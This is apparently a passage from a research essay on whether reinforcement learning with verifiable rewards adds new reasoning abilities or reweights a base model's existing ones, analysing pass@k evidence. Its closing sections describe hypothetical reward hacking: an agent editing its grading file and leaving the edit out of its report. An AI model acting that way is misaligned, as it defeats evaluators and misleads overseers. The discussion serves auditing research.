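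Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions is less well supported. They measured the base model's perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token) on 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems. It was as low as on the base model's own more typical solutions. But a low perplexity can hide a few important tokens that the base model is very unlikely to choose. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering the probability of three tokens to 1% raises the perplexity only to 1.13, yet makes the solution about 700,000 times less probable. The earlier token-replacement experiment on AIME suggests that a few tokens can matter this much.

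For code and visual problems, Yue and colleagues started from models that had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. Those results show what RLVR added to an assistant, so only the maths results bear directly on what it added to a base model.

### What zero successes in 256 attempts means

Pass@k depends on both the model and the number of answers the evaluator samples, so the same problem can look easy or impossible for the same model.

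| Success rate per attempt | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 63% |

If a base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1.2%. The rate could still be 0.5%, or one in a billion. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical.

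Reinforcement learning samples far more responses than an evaluator does. Zhou's training runs made 1,000 updates with 2,048 responses each, or about two million responses. Suppose a useful strategy appears once in 10,000 responses across many similar problems. Even if its frequency never increased, it would appear about 200 times during training, while an evaluator who drew 256 responses would probably never see it. An evaluator can therefore miss a strategy that the base model already had and that appeared often enough for training to reward.

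### Sharper steps or new skills

Long problems make this difficulty worse because the chance of solving one is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as in the earlier three-step example. The table assumes that the steps are independent and that training raises the success rate on each step from 60% to 90%.

| Steps | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
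|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 79% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 0.9% | 12% |

With 10 steps, repeated sampling would usually show that the base model can solve the problem. With 20, the trained model seems to have a skill that the base model lacks, although training has only made it more reliable at steps the base model already got right more than half the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) with four invented symbolic systems, including moves of a Rubik's cube and sums written in a cipher. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Before training, the models failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they reached a success rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of those failed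 problems, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. A model's success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they define a capability by whether the model can solve the problem. They accept that training may not have added any knowledge. An evaluator learns little from the choice of label.

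The measurements of separate steps are more useful because they suggest a better test than pass@k alone. An evaluator can give the base model the correct work up to a certain point and measure how often it gets the next step right. If it succeeds reasonably often at every step, the base model largely explains the trained model's ability. If it almost never gets one step right, training probably added something at that step. The test requires knowing the steps, which is easy for an invented puzzle but harder for a proof that could take many routes. Most of Wang and colleagues' starting models were instruction-tuned, so their experiment doesn't show how well a pretrained model performs the steps.

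### Problems gained

In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning expanding what a model can do. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, to solve mazes shown as pictures. Before training, it never solved a maze with at least five steps or two turns, even in 512 attempts. After training on mazes of up to five steps and two turns, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes in one attempt. With repeated sampling, it also solved some harder mazes, with six or seven steps or with three turns. It failed every maze with eight or more steps or four turns. The reward gave partial credit for each correct move from the start, so the model could learn from attempts that never reached the goal.

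But the starting model's score of zero is suspiciously low. A program that wrote five random moves would find the right sequence once in 1,024 tries on average, so with 512 tries per maze it would solve about 39% of five-step mazes. The starting model did worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error, such as never proposing routes with enough turns. It did solve shorter mazes, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation. Removing such an error is a real improvement, and the trained model does far better than chance, but the initial zero exaggerates how much spatial skill the model lacked. The starting model was also already an assistant, so the result doesn't establish what the pretrained model it was built from could do.

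Yuan and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*) followed individual math problems through training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 265 of 976 held-out problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, it solved 70 of these at least once, but by the end of training it solved only 38.

Many of these gains could be chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has roughly an even chance of being solved in any set of 256 attempts, so it can move from "unsolved" to "solved" when the model hasn't changed. Yuan and colleagues calculate that going from no correct answers to five or more would be unlikely if the success rate had stayed the same. Only 3 of the final 38 problems meet this threshold. Drawing another 256 answers from the base model would show how many of the 265 problems it solves by chance.

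Their next experiment gives better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks they tested. Yet every update made a wrong answer less probable, without directly reinforcing a right one. The probability taken from the wrong answers must have gone to other responses the base model already had some chance of producing, so the model's reach, as measured by pass@256, expanded through reweighting.

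Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a larger gain. They used repeated sampling to find problems that a model could barely solve or not quite solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

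This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside the model, as distillation does. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model raises pass@k at every k. The result is still relevant to finished assistants because developers commonly combine SFT and reinforcement learning, and post-training as a whole may add abilities even if RLVR by itself can't.

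### Problems lost

Two models can solve different problems even if they solve the same number. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) counted the problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained and lost. The table shows their figures alongside those of Yuan and colleagues, all as shares of the whole problem set.

| Training | Only the trained model solves | Only the base model solves |
|---|---|---|
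| Standard RLVR, 7B model (Yuan and colleagues) | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Standard RLVR, 1.5B model (Kim and colleagues) | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Modified RLVR, 1.5B model (Kim and colleagues) | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Sampling an unchanged model twice would also produce gains and losses, in equal numbers on average. In Kim and colleagues' results for standard RLVR, gains and losses are nearly equal, so they are weak evidence of either expansion or shrinkage. In Yuan and colleagues' run, the model lost four times as many problems as it gained, which chance can't plausibly explain.

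The losses probably come from training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so further training on it can't raise that score. But the training can concentrate the model's answers on a few approaches, and this change can spread to other problems through the shared weights. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on the two benchmarks Yuan and colleagues emphasise rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

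Zhou explains why problems that the base model rarely solves are the most vulnerable. When the success rate is 1%, a group of eight training samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training then does nothing to protect the rare solution while updates from other problems change the model. On a separate diagnostic set, pass@256 for such problems fell by 39 points. Applying a KL penalty only on problems like these, to keep the model close to the base model, prevented this drop and brought pass@256 on the original benchmark to 73.0%, about 4 points above the base model.

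This suggests that shrinkage is a side effect of common training recipes rather than a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues also reduced shrinkage by steering training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the reward. Average pass@256 can fall even when a model improves on some problems, so the fall that Yue and colleagues reported doesn't by itself show that RLVR taught the models nothing.

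### Can shrinkage turn into expansion?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that both sides are partly right because they observe different stages of training. In their simplified model, the expected push on an option is proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways, with these invented numbers.

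| Continuation | Chance of success | Early probability | Early push | Later probability | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 50% | +0.096 | 98% | 0 |
| Poor | 20% | 49% | −0.102 | 1% | −0.004 |
| Rare but best | 100% | 1% | +0.006 | 1% | +0.004 |

At first, training reinforces the familiar continuation 16 times as strongly as the best one, because the model samples it much more often. Once the model samples the familiar continuation almost every time, that continuation's success rate is roughly the average, so training stops reinforcing it. The best continuation still succeeds more often than average, so its probability can now rise. Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration, and suggest that short training runs show shrinkage while longer ones can show expansion.

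The second stage depends on the model still sampling the best continuation. A continuation with a probability of 1% appears in a group of eight samples about 8% of the time. If the first stage lowers that probability to one in a million, the continuation may never appear again. Longer training therefore makes expansion possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Yuan and colleagues' run doesn't follow the predicted order, since gains on previously unsolved problems peaked early and losses accumulated later. But they trained on the same roughly 7,500 problems 20 times, which gave the model little new to discover. Yao and colleagues cite other work in which prolonged training led to new solutions. The two-stage account is a plausible way to reconcile these findings, but the amount of training alone doesn't predict which stage a model will be in.

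### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Better scores don't show whether training taught the model an ability or drew out one it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning in general, since both processes can improve accuracy as the training data grows. It proposes an information-theoretic measure to separate them.

Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. That few parameters can hold little of a complex skill, so most of what produced the recovered performance must already have been in the network. The rest of the gap could reflect either new learning or an existing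 ability that takes more adjustment to bring out.

The two studies that Marks and colleagues cite, by Guo and colleagues on rare ciphers and by Donoway and colleagues on chess puzzles, concern skills that pretraining may barely have covered. The models struggled with ciphers, which suggests that post-training depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, but the apparent success at chess suggests that this isn't always so. Two tasks can't establish the general limits of post-training. But if the chess result holds, it is enough to reject the claim that post-training can only elicit abilities the pretrained model already has.

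### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

Exceeding the base model's abilities doesn't imply having new goals. A model that learns to solve harder mazes has gained a skill, but that is no reason to think it will treat users differently. The Assistant could become better at mathematics while keeping the character it inherited from pretraining text.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior substantially without going beyond what the base model could already do. Suppose a base model cheats on a coding task once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning with badly written tests raises the rate to one in two. A set of 256 samples from the base model would include at least one case of cheating 23% of the time, so in the sense used by Yue and colleagues, training may have added nothing. But users would see the trained model cheat half the time, because the reward made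 common something the base model did only rarely. For judging alignment, how often a model does something usually matters more than whether its base model could ever have done it.

The argument about compounding steps applies to misconduct too. For example, to cheat on a task, an agent might have to find the file that grades its work, edit it and leave the edit out of its report. If the base model would take each step 5% of the time, it would complete the sequence once in 8,000 attempts, and an auditor who drew 256 samples would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. If training raised each rate to 80%, the agent would complete the sequence about half the time. An auditor should therefore test the base model on each step separately, as well as on the whole task.

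More reinforcement learning also weakens the case for explaining behavior by the base model, even if the model never learns a new skill, because each round of training can further change which inherited tendencies the model acts on. OpenAI's midtraining experiment supports this, since after reasoning training the earlier documents about AI had no measurable effect on how the model acted as an agent. Many recent recipes have also dropped the KL penalty that would have kept the model near its starting point.

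The dispute over pass@k can't establish how far reinforcement learning has taken leading models beyond their base models. Most of the experiments here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several trained for only 100 to 1,000 updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, and Lambert describes a steep rise in reinforcement-learning compute since then. The experiments also rewarded only correct answers to short, self-contained problems, so the models had little opportunity to learn tendencies such as deceiving a supervisor or seeking more access.

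A more direct test would measure behavior instead of ability, and vary the base model and the rewards separately. Researchers could give two different base models the same long run of reinforcement learning, then train two copies of one base model with different rewards. If the trained models' behavior on unfamiliar tasks depended mainly on the base model, the base model would remain a good explanation of that behavior. If it depended mainly on the rewards, an evaluator would learn more from the training environments than from the base model.
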